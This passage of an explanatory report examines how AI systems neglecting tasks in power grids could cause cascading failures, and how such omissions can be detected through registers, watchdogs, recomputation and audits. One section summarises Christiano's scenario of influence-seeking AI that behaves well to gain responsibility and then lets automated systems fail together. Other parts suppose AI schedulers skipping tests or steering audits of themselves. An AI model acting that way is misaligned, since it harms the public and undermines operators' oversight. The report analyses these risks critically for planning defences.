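They used a model of Poland's grid with 2,383 nodes and a communication network of similar shape. In each simulation, 5% of the nodes failed at random. Once every simulated minute, a control centre collected measurements from the nodes it could still reach and worked out the smallest cuts in demand and generation that would relieve the overloaded lines. The researchers varied the share of grid nodes with a communication link and compared three assumptions about what happens when the power fails:

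| Assumption | Effect of more coupling |
|---|---|
| Communication nodes always keep working on backup power | Less vulnerable |
| A communication node is more likely to fail when more customers near it lose power | Less vulnerable |
| Communication nodes can lose power, and their failure shuts down the generators and customers they serve | More vulnerable |

In the purely topological model, coupling made the system more vulnerable, as Buldyrev and colleagues had found. The more realistic versions gave the opposite result because the control centre could stop an overload before it spread. Korkali and colleagues consider the third assumption extreme, since engineers design real systems to avoid it.

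The study's modelled control centre was better than any real one, because it chose the best possible response based on the measurements it had and acted without delay. The study shows that coupling can reduce risk under plausible conditions, but the benefit in a real grid could be much smaller.

The benefit also depends entirely on the control centre ordering cuts. If an AI system ran the centre and failed to order any, the first two versions of the model would behave like a grid with no communication network. The third would do worse, because failures could still spread through the links. A utility that relied on an AI controller to use its communication links might therefore gain nothing from them when the controller failed to act.

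Connections between grids can limit cascading failures or make them worse. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) models linked networks that can absorb each other's excess load. A few links reduce the largest cascades in each network, but with too many, neighbouring networks pass on more excess load than they absorb. Texas could import very little power in 2021, so more links would probably have helped.

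### What an omission would change in these models

None of these models simulates an AI system that leaves work undone. The translation below is an inference from how the models work.

| Type of omission | What it would probably change | Where this appears in the models |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | How often faults start, and how often equipment fails under stress | OPA's random line failures, its chance that an overloaded line fails, and hidden failures of relays |
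| Dispatch | How much spare capacity is left when the next failure comes | Loading of the lines, and the control centre's cuts in demand |
| Coordination | How easily failures pass from one system to another | The share of nodes that depend on the other network |

The effect of neglected maintenance depends greatly on which of the two parameters it changes. If r is 0.7 and neglect causes 50% more initial faults, total failures and the number of cascades of every size would rise by 50%. If neglect instead raised r to 0.8, perhaps because untrimmed trees or faulty relays brought down more lines during a cascade, total failures would also rise by 50%, but cascades of at least 100 failures would become about 48 times as frequent.

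A utility that compared the two kinds of neglect by their average number of failures would judge them equally serious. An AI system that learned to rank maintenance jobs from those averages would probably make the same mistake. It would have little basis for ranking a test of a relay, which does nothing on most days, above replacing a part that fails often but harmlessly. The relay's probability of failure on demand could supply the information missing from the averages.

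*Cascading Failures and Critical Infrastructures in Future Renewable European Power Systems* (Titz, Kaiser and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing the effect of a dispatch omission. The researchers started from grids that met the N-1 rule and removed every possible pair of lines, about 1.1 billion cases for each scenario, with no adjustment between the two losses. This is equivalent to a second line failing before anyone has made the grid safe again after the first, although the researchers do not describe it that way.

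In every scenario, most blackouts cut off less than 20% of demand. Losses above 80% were rare, but they were around 100 times as frequent in a future zero-carbon grid as in one like today's. Such a grid would carry power over longer distances and have fewer heavy spinning generators to slow sudden changes in frequency. The same missed instruction could therefore do more damage in a few decades than it would now. Titz and colleagues also found that extra line capacity could reduce the risk if operators kept it in reserve instead of selling it for trading. An AI dispatcher that aims to cut costs might treat that reserve as waste.

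These results apply only to some blackouts. OPA and the models of Hines, Korkali and Titz use a simplified calculation that ignores changes in voltage, so none of them could reproduce the overvoltage that brought down Spain's grid in 2025. These simulations are therefore almost no help in estimating the damage from omitting an action that would have controlled voltage, such as connecting a reactor.

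The damage may also depend on when in a cascade someone fails to act. *Cascading Contingency Analysis of Modern Power Systems* (2026) simulated failures on a standard 39-node test grid and found that the risk depended strongly on both the first outage and the path the failures took afterwards. Two cascades with the same start could end very differently, and a single average value of r would hide this.

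The least tested case is one where an AI system changes several parameters at once. In the branching model, 50% more initial faults and a rise in r from 0.7 to 0.8 would together multiply the average number of failures by 2.25 and make cascades of at least 100 failures about 70 times as frequent. The models could represent the same neglect at many utilities by using higher fault rates everywhere, but nobody has measured how much a given omission would raise those rates.

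## How large could the total damage be?

The worst cases so far led to hundreds of deaths or losses of around $100 billion. Investigators attributed none of them to AI, and omissions were often only part of the cause.

| Case | Reach | Length | Main losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota, 2023 | 14 car plants | About two days | About 0.6% of a year's output in Japan |
| North Hyde, 2025 | 71,655 customers, including an airport | Under a day | £80 million to £100 million, by the airlines' own estimate |
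| Camp Fire, 2018 | One town and its surroundings | Hours | 85 deaths and 18,804 buildings |
| US infant formula, 2022 | Roughly 16% of national supply | Emergency rules for about 16 months | No overall figure |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | About 55 million people | Up to about 16 hours | Eight confirmed deaths, and an estimated 167 excess deaths in Spain |
| North America, 2003 | About 50 million people | Up to four days in the US | $4 billion to $10 billion in the US, and about 90 excess deaths in New York City |
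| Texas, 2021 | More than 4.5 million people | Up to four days | At least 210 deaths and $80 billion to $130 billion |

The number of people cut off is a poor guide to the damage. Fewer than a tenth as many people lost power in Texas as in 2003, but the economic loss was at least eight times as large. (Some of that loss came from the freeze itself, which would have burst pipes even with the power on.)

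### What the total depends on

The average damage from a neglected task is roughly a product of five things:

Damage ≈ sites × gap × demand rate × spread × loss per failure

The gap is how long the neglect lasts before anyone notices, and the demand rate is how often a site needs the missing work. The spread is the total number of failures per initial failure, including the initial one. The loss per failure depends largely on how fast people can restore service.

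Suppose an AI scheduler neglects the standby pumps at ten waterworks for two years, and each site needs its pump once every 20 years. On average, one site will fail during that time. If that failure causes one more, and each costs $5 million a day for two days, the damage is $20 million. If staff had noticed the neglect after a month, the average damage would have been less than $1 million.

Bad weather can raise several of these factors at once. A storm might mean that all ten waterworks need their pumps in the same week, while blocked roads delay the repair crews. An estimate based on ordinary values for each factor would not account for this.

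Restoration matters most when a whole grid goes down. From 31 December 2026, Britain's standard is to restore 60% of demand in every region within 24 hours and all of it within five days. Engineers would begin with power stations that can start without outside electricity, build small islands of supply around them and then join the islands. Britain has never had a total shutdown, so NESO's *Electricity System Restoration Assurance Framework* (2024) relies on modelling, which put the average time to reach 60% at 33.7 hours. NESO has since reported improvements, but the self-starting stations are standby equipment, so skipping their tests could prolong a blackout.

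Losses do not rise in proportion to the hours without power. In February 2025, a blackout cut off more than 90% of Chile's population for several hours. *Zero Energy Day* (Gonzales, Ito and Reguant, 2026) found that economic activity fell by 35% that day, but that half of the loss was recovered on later days, leaving a lasting loss of about 0.05% of a year's activity.

Simple estimates of blackout losses may be too high for short blackouts and too low for long ones. People can postpone shopping for a day, but they can't recover spoiled medicine. RMI, a clean energy nonprofit, argues that the usual methods undercount the cost of long outages because losses compound while the grid stays down (Carrier Management, 2026).

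### Twenty operators and one cause

AI could change the total damage most through the number of sites affected. Suppose that 20 operators each have a 5% chance of neglecting the same task this year, so that on average one of them does. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that five or more neglect it is about 0.3%, and the chance that all 20 do is practically zero. If a single shared cause, such as a flaw in an AI model they all use, determines whether they neglect it, the chance that all 20 do is 5%, even though the average is still one.

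Expected damage would probably be higher if the operators' mistakes shared a cause than if they were independent, because a utility in trouble relies on its neighbours for power and repair crews. Assume for illustration that each of 20 operators has a 5% chance of neglect and that damage grows with the square of the number who neglect their systems, so neglect by one does 1 unit of damage and neglect by all 20 does 400. The average damage is then about 2 units with independent mistakes and 20 with a shared cause.

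A shared model might also be better than whatever each operator would use alone. With these figures, it would do less damage on average only if its chance of neglecting the task was below about 0.5%, a tenth of the operators' own rate.

A task neglected at 20 operators does not immediately cause 20 failures. If the neglected part breaks at random, the first breakdown may come months before the next and warn the other operators, provided they know they use the same software. But if the task was protecting equipment from frost, a single cold front could cause failures at all 20 operators on the same night.

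### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Tests of language models suggest that operators can't rely on AI systems from different companies to make independent mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

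Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another (*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*). On 51 of 1,000 items, all nine disagreed with the majority of 100 human raters. If the models had made mistakes independently, this would have been expected on fewer than one item. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models gave about as much information as two independent ones.

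If neglect were correlated to that degree across the 20 operators, the average damage in the example would be about 9 units, nearly half the damage from a fully shared cause. The correlation figure comes from language puzzles, so this estimate is only an indication of how much partial correlation could matter.

Even the correlation between pairs of systems can understate how often all of them fail together. For example, three AI systems might each fail half the time, with the first two failing independently and the third failing exactly when the first two both work or both fail. Any two of the systems are independent, but all three fail together a quarter of the time, twice as often as three fully independent systems would.

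Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a gap of about this size in practice. On 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models were wrong on the same 17 (5.2%), while a calculation from pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The size of the gap is uncertain because 17 problems is a small number and a mistake in the answer key would make every model appear wrong at once. Chen also found that errors were only slightly more correlated within a model family than between families, so switching to another supplier may add little independence.

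Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, explain why adding more models does not solve the problem. If N models each make errors with variance σ² and average correlation ρ, then:

Variance of the average error = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

As the number of models grows, the independent part of the variance in their average shrinks, but the part due to correlation between models does not. In a test of seven models on 64 trading decisions, the correlated part was about half the variance of a single model. The correlation was higher between more capable models.

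Correlated behaviour did no harm in the simulated market while the models had accurate information. The price stayed closer to the asset's true value as more models took part. But when every model read the same commentary, which falsely described the displayed value as 25% to 30% too high, pricing errors reached five to seven times the baseline. Utilities that share a good forecast could likewise do better than utilities with separate poor ones, but only while the shared forecast remains accurate.

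None of these tests involved infrastructure, and Ross and colleagues leave open whether their results hold outside finance. Utilities also use older kinds of machine learning, and a ranking system trained on one company's records may have more distinctive blind spots than a general language model.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), writing about decisions such as hiring and lending in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that a quick analogy with crops, where planting a single species risks total failure, is not enough to condemn shared algorithms. They also doubt that a shared algorithm makes the same people more likely to be shut out everywhere. But power companies depend on each other's spare capacity, so simultaneous failure does harm among them that it need not do among employers.

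The shared cause could also be an outage at a provider rather than a flaw in a model. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that a few cloud and model providers could become single points of failure. If one of them went offline, every AI scheduler that relied on it would stop at once. The outage would be obvious, unlike a flaw that made all the schedulers skip the same test.

### Christiano's correlated automation failure

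The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a much larger version of this problem in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argued that training keeps whatever performs well, and that an influence-seeking system has a reason to perform well because doing so earns it more responsibility. Such systems would be hard to tell apart from honest ones, and society would come to depend on both.

Eventually people could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together. Christiano argues that the influence-seeking systems would then have less reason to keep behaving well. The most likely trigger would be a crisis such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems would fail, conditions would become stranger, and other systems would fail because nobody had trained them for this.

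That last step requires only heavy dependence on AI and a crisis unlike the training data, so it could happen without the AI having any motive. Sharma and Pursiainen give this some support. They expect AI in infrastructure to become unpredictable in new conditions, where it might fail to act or repeat earlier responses. Correlated failure is therefore plausible even to someone who rejects the rest of the argument.

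The step about influence is much more speculative. Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. An AI system that let the grid collapse would also have to expect to benefit, even though it needs electricity to run. The argument also assumes more dependence than utilities had reached in 2026, when people still ran most control rooms, so it is best read as a warning about where growing dependence could lead.

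### Estimates in the trillions

*Business Blackout* (2015), a report by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge, gives the best-known estimate of the damage from a very large blackout. In its scenario, attackers use malware to damage 50 generators in the northeastern United States, and 93 million people lose power. The estimated loss is $243 billion if restoring 90% of supply takes two weeks. In the most extreme version, where 100 generators are damaged and restoration takes four weeks, the estimate rises to $1,024 billion.

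Insurers and researchers have published other large figures. Insurance Journal's *Extreme Solar Blackouts May Cost U.S. More Than $40 Billion Daily* (2017) covers a study of solar storms, and The Insurer's *Lloyd's space weather scenario sees $2.4 trillion economic impact* covers a later one from Lloyd's. Insurance Journal's *Major Cyber Attack Could Cost Global Economy $3.5 Trillion* (2023) describes another Lloyd's scenario, about payment systems.

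| Scenario | Cause | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| Northeastern US blackout | Attack on generators | $243 billion to $1,024 billion over five years |
| Blackout affecting 66% of the US population | Solar storm | $41.5 billion a day, plus $7 billion through international supply chains |
| Worldwide space weather | Solar storm | $2.4 trillion |
| Failure of a major payments system | Cyberattack | $3.5 trillion over five years |

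These are all attacks or natural hazards, not omissions. The results also depend heavily on assumptions. Lloyd's assumes that exports from the blacked-out area stop completely, and that consumption and labour productivity there fall by half until the power returns. In the $243 billion version, businesses lose only $61 billion in sales directly. Most of the rest comes from modelled effects on the wider economy.

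The estimates also don't agree well with each other. The milder Lloyd's scenario works out to about $690 per person per day without power, and the solar study to about $190 within the United States.

In the Lloyd's scenario, some areas go without power for up to two weeks because power companies will not reconnect their generators until they know what damaged the others. A serious AI failure by omission could cause a similar delay, since a utility might hesitate to restart equipment if it did not know which other checks the software had skipped.

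The scenario starts with attackers who take control of the generators and use that control to destroy them. An AI system that only left work undone could leave generators poorly protected, but something else would have to damage them at dozens of sites at about the same time. The trillion-dollar figures are therefore weak evidence of how much damage omission alone could cause.

Governments also prepare for very large outages that they consider unlikely. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) rates a national power outage as unlikely, but catastrophic because water, communications and transport would quickly fail too. The register has a new entry for "digital resilience failure", which draws on the global IT outage of July 2024. Its scenarios describe the worst plausible version of each risk, so they are not forecasts.

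### Would a year without power kill most people?

Some campaigners for better grid protection claim that a year-long national blackout would kill most of the population. The claim is contested, and there is no direct evidence for it because no modern country has had such a blackout.

Extrapolating from known blackouts gives a much lower figure. In Texas, at least 210 people died out of about 4.5 million who lost power. If the outages lasted one to four days on average, then at the same daily death rate, between 0.4% and 1.7% of a population would die in a year without power. For the United States, that is still more than a million people.

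The extrapolation could be too low or too high. Deaths might accelerate once clean water, medicine and generator fuel ran out, and supporters of the claim assume they would. But people would move away, governments would ration food, and other countries would send help. For more than half the population to die, nearly all of these responses would have to fail for months.

The assumption that power would stay off for a year is also doubtful. Even in the most extreme Lloyd's scenario, 90% of supply returns within four weeks. For an outage to last a year, so much large equipment would have to be destroyed that manufacturers could not replace it sooner. Protective relays make such destruction less likely, although an omission that disabled many of them would weaken that protection.

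### What keeps most omissions small

An omission can go unnoticed for years, but people notice a blackout within seconds. They can then stop relying on the software, which would make it hard for a neglectful AI system to keep doing damage after its first large failure.

Operators also differ in their equipment, rules and software, so a flaw that matters at one company may be harmless at another. Their resources vary widely too, according to a 2024 workshop report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. This probably slows the spread of any one AI system, but poorer utilities may be less able to check what they buy. The report recommends that companies share staff and expertise in emergencies. That would help against a local failure, but much less if the companies expected to help had the same problem.

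Relays, pressure valves and other physical protections work without input from an AI system. An AI system that only schedules maintenance cannot switch them off, but it can leave them untested, so the protections come to depend on the system they are meant to guard against.

Finally, people can often run equipment by hand. This can shorten an outage, but it is too slow to prevent one that develops in seconds, like the collapse in Spain.

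### When staff lose their skills

All of these limits except the physical protections depend directly on skilled people, and even the protections need someone who can test them. The US and Australian cybersecurity agencies warn that reliance on AI can erode manual skills, which could weaken nearly all of these limits. Measurements of how fast utilities lose such skills are hard to find, so the size of this effect is unknown.

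Operators' loss of skill would be easy to overlook, because a control room with rusty staff performs normally while the software works. Many utilities could also lose the same skills at about the same time if they automate the same tasks in the same decade, even if they buy different AI systems.

Experienced staff would not always cope either. Sharma and Pursiainen point out that stress and too much information impair human judgement in a crisis. They recommend simulation-based training and exercises, and NESO already trains its control room engineers on specific restoration scenarios. A utility could also run some equipment manually on a regular schedule, which would cost money but show whether its staff still could.

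### Four levels of damage

The levels below are a judgement based on the cases and models described so far, and no one has calculated probabilities for them.

| Level | Possible damage | Conditions required | How likely from AI omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | A district or one large customer loses service for hours or a day | One neglected task, one moment when it matters, and a missing or faulty backup | To be expected sooner or later |
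| Regional | Millions of people lose service for days, with possibly hundreds of deaths and tens of billions of dollars in losses | Neglect at many sites or a missed control action, during severe weather or with little spare capacity | Plausible, most likely as one cause among several |
| National | Tens of millions of people lose power for between half a day and several days | A weakened grid, a cascade that automatic protection fails to stop, and no time for people to step in | Unlikely in any one year, but possible |
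| Beyond | Several countries or a whole continent lose essential services for weeks | A cause shared by many operators, a crisis that tests them all together, widespread equipment damage, and failed restoration | Very unlikely while AI mostly advises and people can still take over |

Financial losses do not always rise with these levels. Judging by Texas and Spain, a regional disaster in a deep freeze could cost more than a national blackout on a mild day. A national blackout can also happen without an attack or unusual weather. Gonzales and colleagues note that a fuel shortage in March 2026 left about ten million people in Cuba without power for some 29 hours.

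The judgement about the highest level is the least certain, because it depends on conditions that could change together. If utilities gave AI more authority, relied on fewer models and let manual skills fade, a shared flaw would reach more sites and people would take longer to restore service. A utility could have sensible reasons for each change and might have no way of knowing its neighbours were making them too.

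## How can a missing action be noticed in time?

An investigator can find a harmful command by reading the record of what the system did, but an omission leaves no entry of its own. People can notice it only by comparing what happened with a list of what was due, and that list has to come from a source other than the system they are checking.

Suppose a manager asks the oil-test scheduler every week for a list of overdue work orders. The scheduler never raised an order for the bad result in March, so the list is empty. But if the laboratory also sends the manager its own list of bad results, the manager can see in March, five months before the transformer fails, that one of them has no matching work order.

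### Registers of open findings

The simplest independent list is a register in which every bad finding stays open until someone records what they did about it. At North Hyde the bad oil reading was on file, but nobody had acted on it, and no check revealed this. After the fire, NESO recommended that energy companies regularly review their outstanding items, especially where follow-up depends on manual steps.

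The way a company creates its work orders affects how easily one can go missing. According to Cliteur and colleagues, National Grid creates repair orders in two ways. In one, software generates the order automatically from inspection data. In the other, an engineer reviews the equipment's health data and creates the order by hand, so a repair can be missed if the engineer forgets to create the order.

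A register also has to separate postponed work from forgotten work. National Grid postponed 10.8% of its required work orders, within its own limit of 15%. It left another 11.1% undone because other orders duplicated or replaced them. Most of these decisions were probably sound, but the auditors could not tell from the data how long the postponed jobs waited. Ofgem has since asked the company to track postponed work with performance indicators, and to involve NESO when the grid cannot spare the equipment. National Grid has promised to set target dates for repairing defects by the end of 2026.

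Registers miss anything that nobody enters. On site visits, Cliteur and colleagues found visible corrosion that had no work order. They also found that staff recorded descriptions of equipment less accurately than measurements, to avoid creating duplicate orders. A register that creates too much paperwork can therefore discourage the entries it depends on. Registers would also miss a bad oil result that an AI scheduler had wrongly entered as good.

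### Signals that the system is still running

A heartbeat is a short message that a system sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. A watchdog timer is a separate device or program that raises an alarm, or switches to a backup, when the expected signal does not arrive. According to the computer science blog Decentralized Thoughts, if a server sends a heartbeat every Λ seconds and messages take at most Δ seconds to arrive, its backup can declare a fault after Λ + Δ seconds of silence. With a heartbeat every 10 seconds and a maximum delay of 2 seconds, the backup waits 12 seconds.

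A watchdog could have warned FirstEnergy's operators in 2003 that their alarm software had stopped. NERC's *Reliability Coordinator Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities*, a North American standard, now requires each regional coordinator, as MISO was then, to have a monitor that notifies its operators when the alarm processor fails. Federal regulators approved the standard in 2016, 13 years after the blackout.

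Heartbeats are good at catching crashes but often miss work that a running system fails to do. The oil-test scheduler could send one every ten seconds while ignoring every bad result. A more useful signal would include a count of the work done. If the laboratory sends 412 results in a week and the scheduler reports processing 409, someone can look for the other three. The count still would not reveal a result that the scheduler had read and wrongly cleared.

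Silence can also be ambiguous. If one server receives nothing from another, either the second cannot send or the first cannot receive. Decentralized Thoughts shows that when both faults are possible, two servers cannot reliably determine which of them has failed and may accept conflicting commands. A backup controller that took over after a silence might therefore issue commands while the original controller was still doing so. Adding a third server solves the problem if no more than one of the three is faulty.

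### Tests and sensors

A test of standby equipment has to cover the whole function. For example, starting a backup generator with nothing connected to it does not show that the generator can power a hospital. Proof that a test took place should come from the equipment itself, for instance from a relay's event log, so that a utility does not have to trust an AI agent's report that it ran the test.

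Sensors that monitor equipment continuously can detect a fault before the next test. NESO says such sensors might have detected electrical discharges at North Hyde before the fire. Ofgem had allowed National Grid £18.65 million for advanced monitoring, but the company decided North Hyde did not meet its criteria, which included the age and past performance of the equipment. Few companies can afford sensors everywhere. If a company uses the same ranking to place sensors and schedule maintenance, equipment with a fault that the ranking misses may get neither.

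### Recomputing the schedule

A second system can work out what the first should have done and compare that with what it did. NESO does this for its own control room. Power plants and batteries in Britain offer to raise or lower their output at a stated price, and engineers choose among the offers to balance the grid. For every five-minute period, a separate calculation finds the cheapest set of offers that would have met the need. NESO's *Skip rates* defines a skip as an available offer that the control room passed over for a more expensive one.

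NESO's *Dispatch Transparency Forum* (2026) gives an example with 11 offers of one megawatt-hour each, numbered from cheapest to most expensive. The grid needs five megawatt-hours, and the engineers accept offers 1, 2, 5, 6 and 9. The cheapest choice would have been offers 1 to 5, so they skipped offers 3 and 4. The skip rate is two out of five, or 40%.

Some of these skips are not mistakes. In the example, one skipped offer came from a plant that was already helping to steady the grid's frequency, and the engineers accepted one of the others to get a plant ready for the same job. Excluding both reduces the skip rate to one in four.

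Skips can also be justified because the calculation considers each five-minute period separately, while engineers plan for the whole day. Suppose a battery is on the wrong side of a congested power line. If the engineers pay its owner not to export power, the owner may try to export again in the next period and need another payment. Passing over the battery counts as a skip but may cost less over the day.

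The result depends heavily on the baseline. LCP Delta, the consultancy that developed the method, at first counted every cheaper offer as one the engineers should have used. It later counted only the cheapest set that would have met the need. Modo Energy (2025), an analysis company, reports skip rates from 8% to 80% in early 2025, when NESO was publishing two versions of the rate.

The comparison seems to have helped NESO improve. Dyke (2026), in *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps*, reports that the skip rate fell from 43% in January 2025 to 32% that December, and credits many small changes, including better data for the control room. The rate for batteries fell from an average of 49% in the first half of 2025 to 38% a year later, according to ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform* (2026). Both figures are still above NESO's overall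 target of 30% for the first half of 2026.

Skips waste about £2.9 million a month, according to NESO, but do not usually endanger the supply. A utility could use the same approach for safety, with a second program that checks every few minutes whether the grid still meets the N-1 rule and, if not, what action is due. The utility would have to start saving the inputs early. NESO, for example, cannot calculate comparable skip rates for dates before December 2024 because it did not keep all the data.

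### Auditing a sample

Recomputing every decision may be too expensive, especially if an engineer has to visit the equipment. The alternative is to check some decisions at random. Suppose that an AI scheduler wrongly drops 1% of its tasks. Each random check then has a 99% chance of landing on a task that the scheduler handled correctly. The chance that all of n checks do so is 0.99ⁿ, so:

Chance of finding at least one dropped task = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

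If a system drops 1% of its tasks, it takes at least 299 random checks to have a 95% chance of finding a dropped one. As a rule of thumb, the number of checks needed for that chance is three divided by the share of dropped tasks, so a rate of 0.1% would take about 3,000.

If all 299 checks find nothing wrong, the utility can be fairly confident that the scheduler drops fewer than 1% of its tasks, but not that it drops none. This assumes that the auditor recognises every mistake. An auditor who overlooked one in five would need 373 checks for the same confidence.

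Audits can also be too slow. At ten checks a week, 299 checks would take about seven months, but the transformer failed five months after the bad oil result.

The bigger problem is that random checks treat all tasks as equally important. Suppose the scheduler handles 10,000 tasks a year and drops only five, but all five are among the 200 tasks that protect hospitals or large substations. Random checks would probably miss them. If the utility knows which 200 tasks are critical, it can set aside 90 of its 299 checks for them:

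| How the utility uses 299 checks | What the scheduler dropped | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| All at random | 100 tasks of any kind | 95% |
| All at random | 5 critical tasks | 14% |
| 90 on critical tasks, 209 on the rest | 5 critical tasks | 95% |

The utility would need about 4,500 purely random checks to reach a 95% chance of detection for the five critical tasks. The weighted audit is only slightly less sensitive to drops among the other 9,800 tasks. Its 209 checks on them have a 95% chance of finding a dropped task if the scheduler drops about 1.4% of them, instead of 1%.

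Weighting works only if the utility knows which tasks are critical. The AI scheduler should not decide this, because it would then influence which of its own decisions people check. Other rankings can be wrong. An audit weighted by National Grid's health scores would have given little attention to the transformer at North Hyde. This is a good reason to keep some checks random.

An auditor who samples from work orders can't find an order that was never issued. The auditor has to start from the laboratory's results, or from the equipment itself, and work out which orders should have followed.

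### An impossible sum

*The Fault Detection Problem* (Haeberlen and Kuznetsov, 2009) shows what checks like these can achieve in principle in networks of computers, called nodes, that each follow a known program and send each other messages. In the paper's model, a node commits an omission fault if it does not send a message that a correct node would send, and a commission fault if it sends messages that a correct node would not send.

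They illustrate the difficulty of finding the culprit with a sum. Nodes F and H each have to send a number from 1 to 10 to node D, which adds the two and sends the total to node K. K receives 23. The total cannot be more than 20, so at least one of the three nodes is faulty, but there are several possible explanations:

| F sends | H sends | D reports | Who is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 5 | 23 | F |
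| 7 | 16 | 23 | H |
| 7 | 5 | 23 | D |
| 11 | 12 | 23 | F and H |

D, F and H form the suspect set, the smallest group known to contain at least one party at fault. Signed messages can shrink this set and so locate the fault more precisely. If D can produce a message of 18 signed by F, anyone can see that F broke the rules.

Suppose instead that K receives nothing. D may have failed to send the total, or it may still be waiting for a number from F or H. Any of the three could again be at fault, but this time there may be no signed message to show which. Similarly, a missing work order could be the fault of the laboratory, the scheduler or the software that passes data between them.

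### Which faults anyone can detect

Haeberlen and Kuznetsov require that a detection method eventually identify at least one faulty node and never permanently accuse a correct one. They divide all possible faults into four classes and prove that a method can meet these requirements for only two, omission and commission.

The other two classes are undetectable for different reasons. With a non-observable fault, everything the correct nodes observe is consistent with the whole network working properly. With an ambiguous fault, the correct nodes can detect that something is wrong, but not whether the faulty node is in the suspected group. The proof compares two possible histories that look identical to the correct nodes. They should report a fault in the group in only one of these histories, so no method can be right in both. Adding more nodes to the suspect set can make an ambiguous fault detectable,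 but the report then locates the fault less precisely.

### Why a missing message costs more to detect

A node can prove a commission fault by showing the signed messages to everyone else, but it has no such proof of an omission, because the missing message may only be late. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov measure the overhead of detection as the number of messages that correct nodes must send, in the worst case, for each message in the original work. Here N is the number of nodes and f is the largest number that could be faulty. The last column gives an example with 20 nodes, up to ten of which could be faulty.

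| Type of fault | Must all correct nodes agree on the culprit? | Cost | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission | No | f + 2 | 12 |
| Commission | Yes | f + 2 | 12 |
| Omission | No | 3f + 4 | 34 |
| Omission | Yes | (N − 1)² | 361 |

Three of these overheads are linear, so they roughly double when the number of possible faulty nodes doubles. The last is quadratic, so it roughly quadruples when a large network doubles in size. When a late message arrives, every node has to stop suspecting the sender. In the worst case, this happens after every message.

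The quadratic overhead applies when half or more of the nodes could be faulty. If fewer than half could be faulty, the network can leave detection to a committee of 2f + 1 nodes, where f is the maximum number of faulty nodes, and accept the view of the committee's majority. The overhead for N nodes is then about N × (2f + 1), or 140 for 20 nodes with at most three faulty.

### Suspected or exposed

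In an earlier paper, Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, built a working detection system around the difference between suspecting a node and exposing it. It works as follows:

1. Each node logs every message it sends or receives. Each log entry includes a code calculated from the previous one, so nobody can change an old entry without breaking the chain.
2. The sender and receiver of each message give each other signed statements about their log entries.
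3. Other nodes, called witnesses, regularly request the log and run its inputs through a trusted copy of the node's software.
4. If the results differ from the log, the witnesses have proof that any other node can check, and the faulty node is exposed for good.
5. If a node does not answer a message or a request for its log, the others suspect it until it does.

Correct nodes can only suspect a node that ignores some messages but never sends a wrong one, because a slow network could make a correct node look the same. They can still refuse to deal with the suspect until it responds.

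Haeberlen and colleagues tested this on a network of 100 computers that passed a video stream to each other. When one computer received the video but never forwarded it, the others stopped sending it anything. When it forwarded data only after a witness challenged it, it still received most of the video but had to send more data than if it had cooperated from the start.

A utility could treat its scheduler in a similar way. If a transformer's oil test came back bad and no work order followed, the utility would suspect the scheduler until it issued the order or gave a reason that an engineer accepted. Meanwhile, the utility could send someone to look at the transformer without first proving who was at fault.

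### Where infrastructure differs from the models

The 2009 model assumes that messages can take any length of time to arrive. Infrastructure often has deadlines, which make omissions much easier to detect. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov point out that if everyone knows how long communication and processing can take, people can establish that an omission has occurred and suspect the culprit permanently. If a work order is due within seven days and there is none on day eight, that is evidence of an omission. This is a strong reason to give every duty a deadline, including the repairs for which National Grid had none.

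Infrastructure is harder in other ways. The model assumes that every message eventually arrives and carries a signature, but control rooms also use the telephone. Messages are the only evidence in the model, so it cannot show whether a crew trimmed a tree. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a faulty weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. Its messages follow the rules, and only another station or a satellite image could reveal the mistake. Grids do have many sensors that can provide such independent evidence.

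Both papers also assume someone can say exactly what a correct node would do. PeerReview requires software that always gives the same output for the same inputs, so that witnesses can repeat its work. A language model may not meet this condition. GPT-4o's shifting answers to Himmelreich's trolley question suggest as much. If a witness reran an AI scheduler and got a different answer, the mismatch would not show whether either answer was wrong. It would be easier to check the scheduler's output against written rules, such as a limit for each oil test.

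Even a perfect detector catches only omissions that break a rule. Haeberlen and colleagues describe a shared storage system in which users may choose how much space to contribute. If the rules allow zero, a user who contributes nothing has complied and will not be flagged. Spain's solar plants were in a similar position when they kept to their fixed settings while the voltage rose.

PeerReview also needs at least one witness that is not itself faulty for any node that might be, and its main response to suspect nodes is to isolate them. A utility cannot isolate the system that balances its grid unless it has a replacement ready, such as conventional software or operators who still know how to do the job.

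### The price of checking

Checking takes capacity away from the original work. In one of PeerReview's tests, file servers could handle only about a third as many requests when each also acted as a witness for two others. In an email system, five witnesses per node raised average network traffic from 18 to 80.5 kilobits per second.

Accepting a small risk of missing a fault greatly reduces the number of witnesses needed to check each node. In a system of 1,000 nodes, of which up to 100 could be faulty, each node would need 100 witnesses to guarantee that at least one of them is sound. If the operators accept a 0.1% chance that some node has only faulty witnesses, the PeerReview formula gives six per node. The formula assumes in effect that choosing more witnesses makes it much less likely that all are faulty, but six witnesses that all used the same flawed AI model would be no better than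 one.

Computing for a few thousand oil tests a year would cost little, and people's time would cost much more. If each of the 299 audit checks took an engineer half an hour, the audit would take about four weeks of full-time work. That seems cheap for a large utility, though checks that require switching off a transformer would cost far more.

### False alarms

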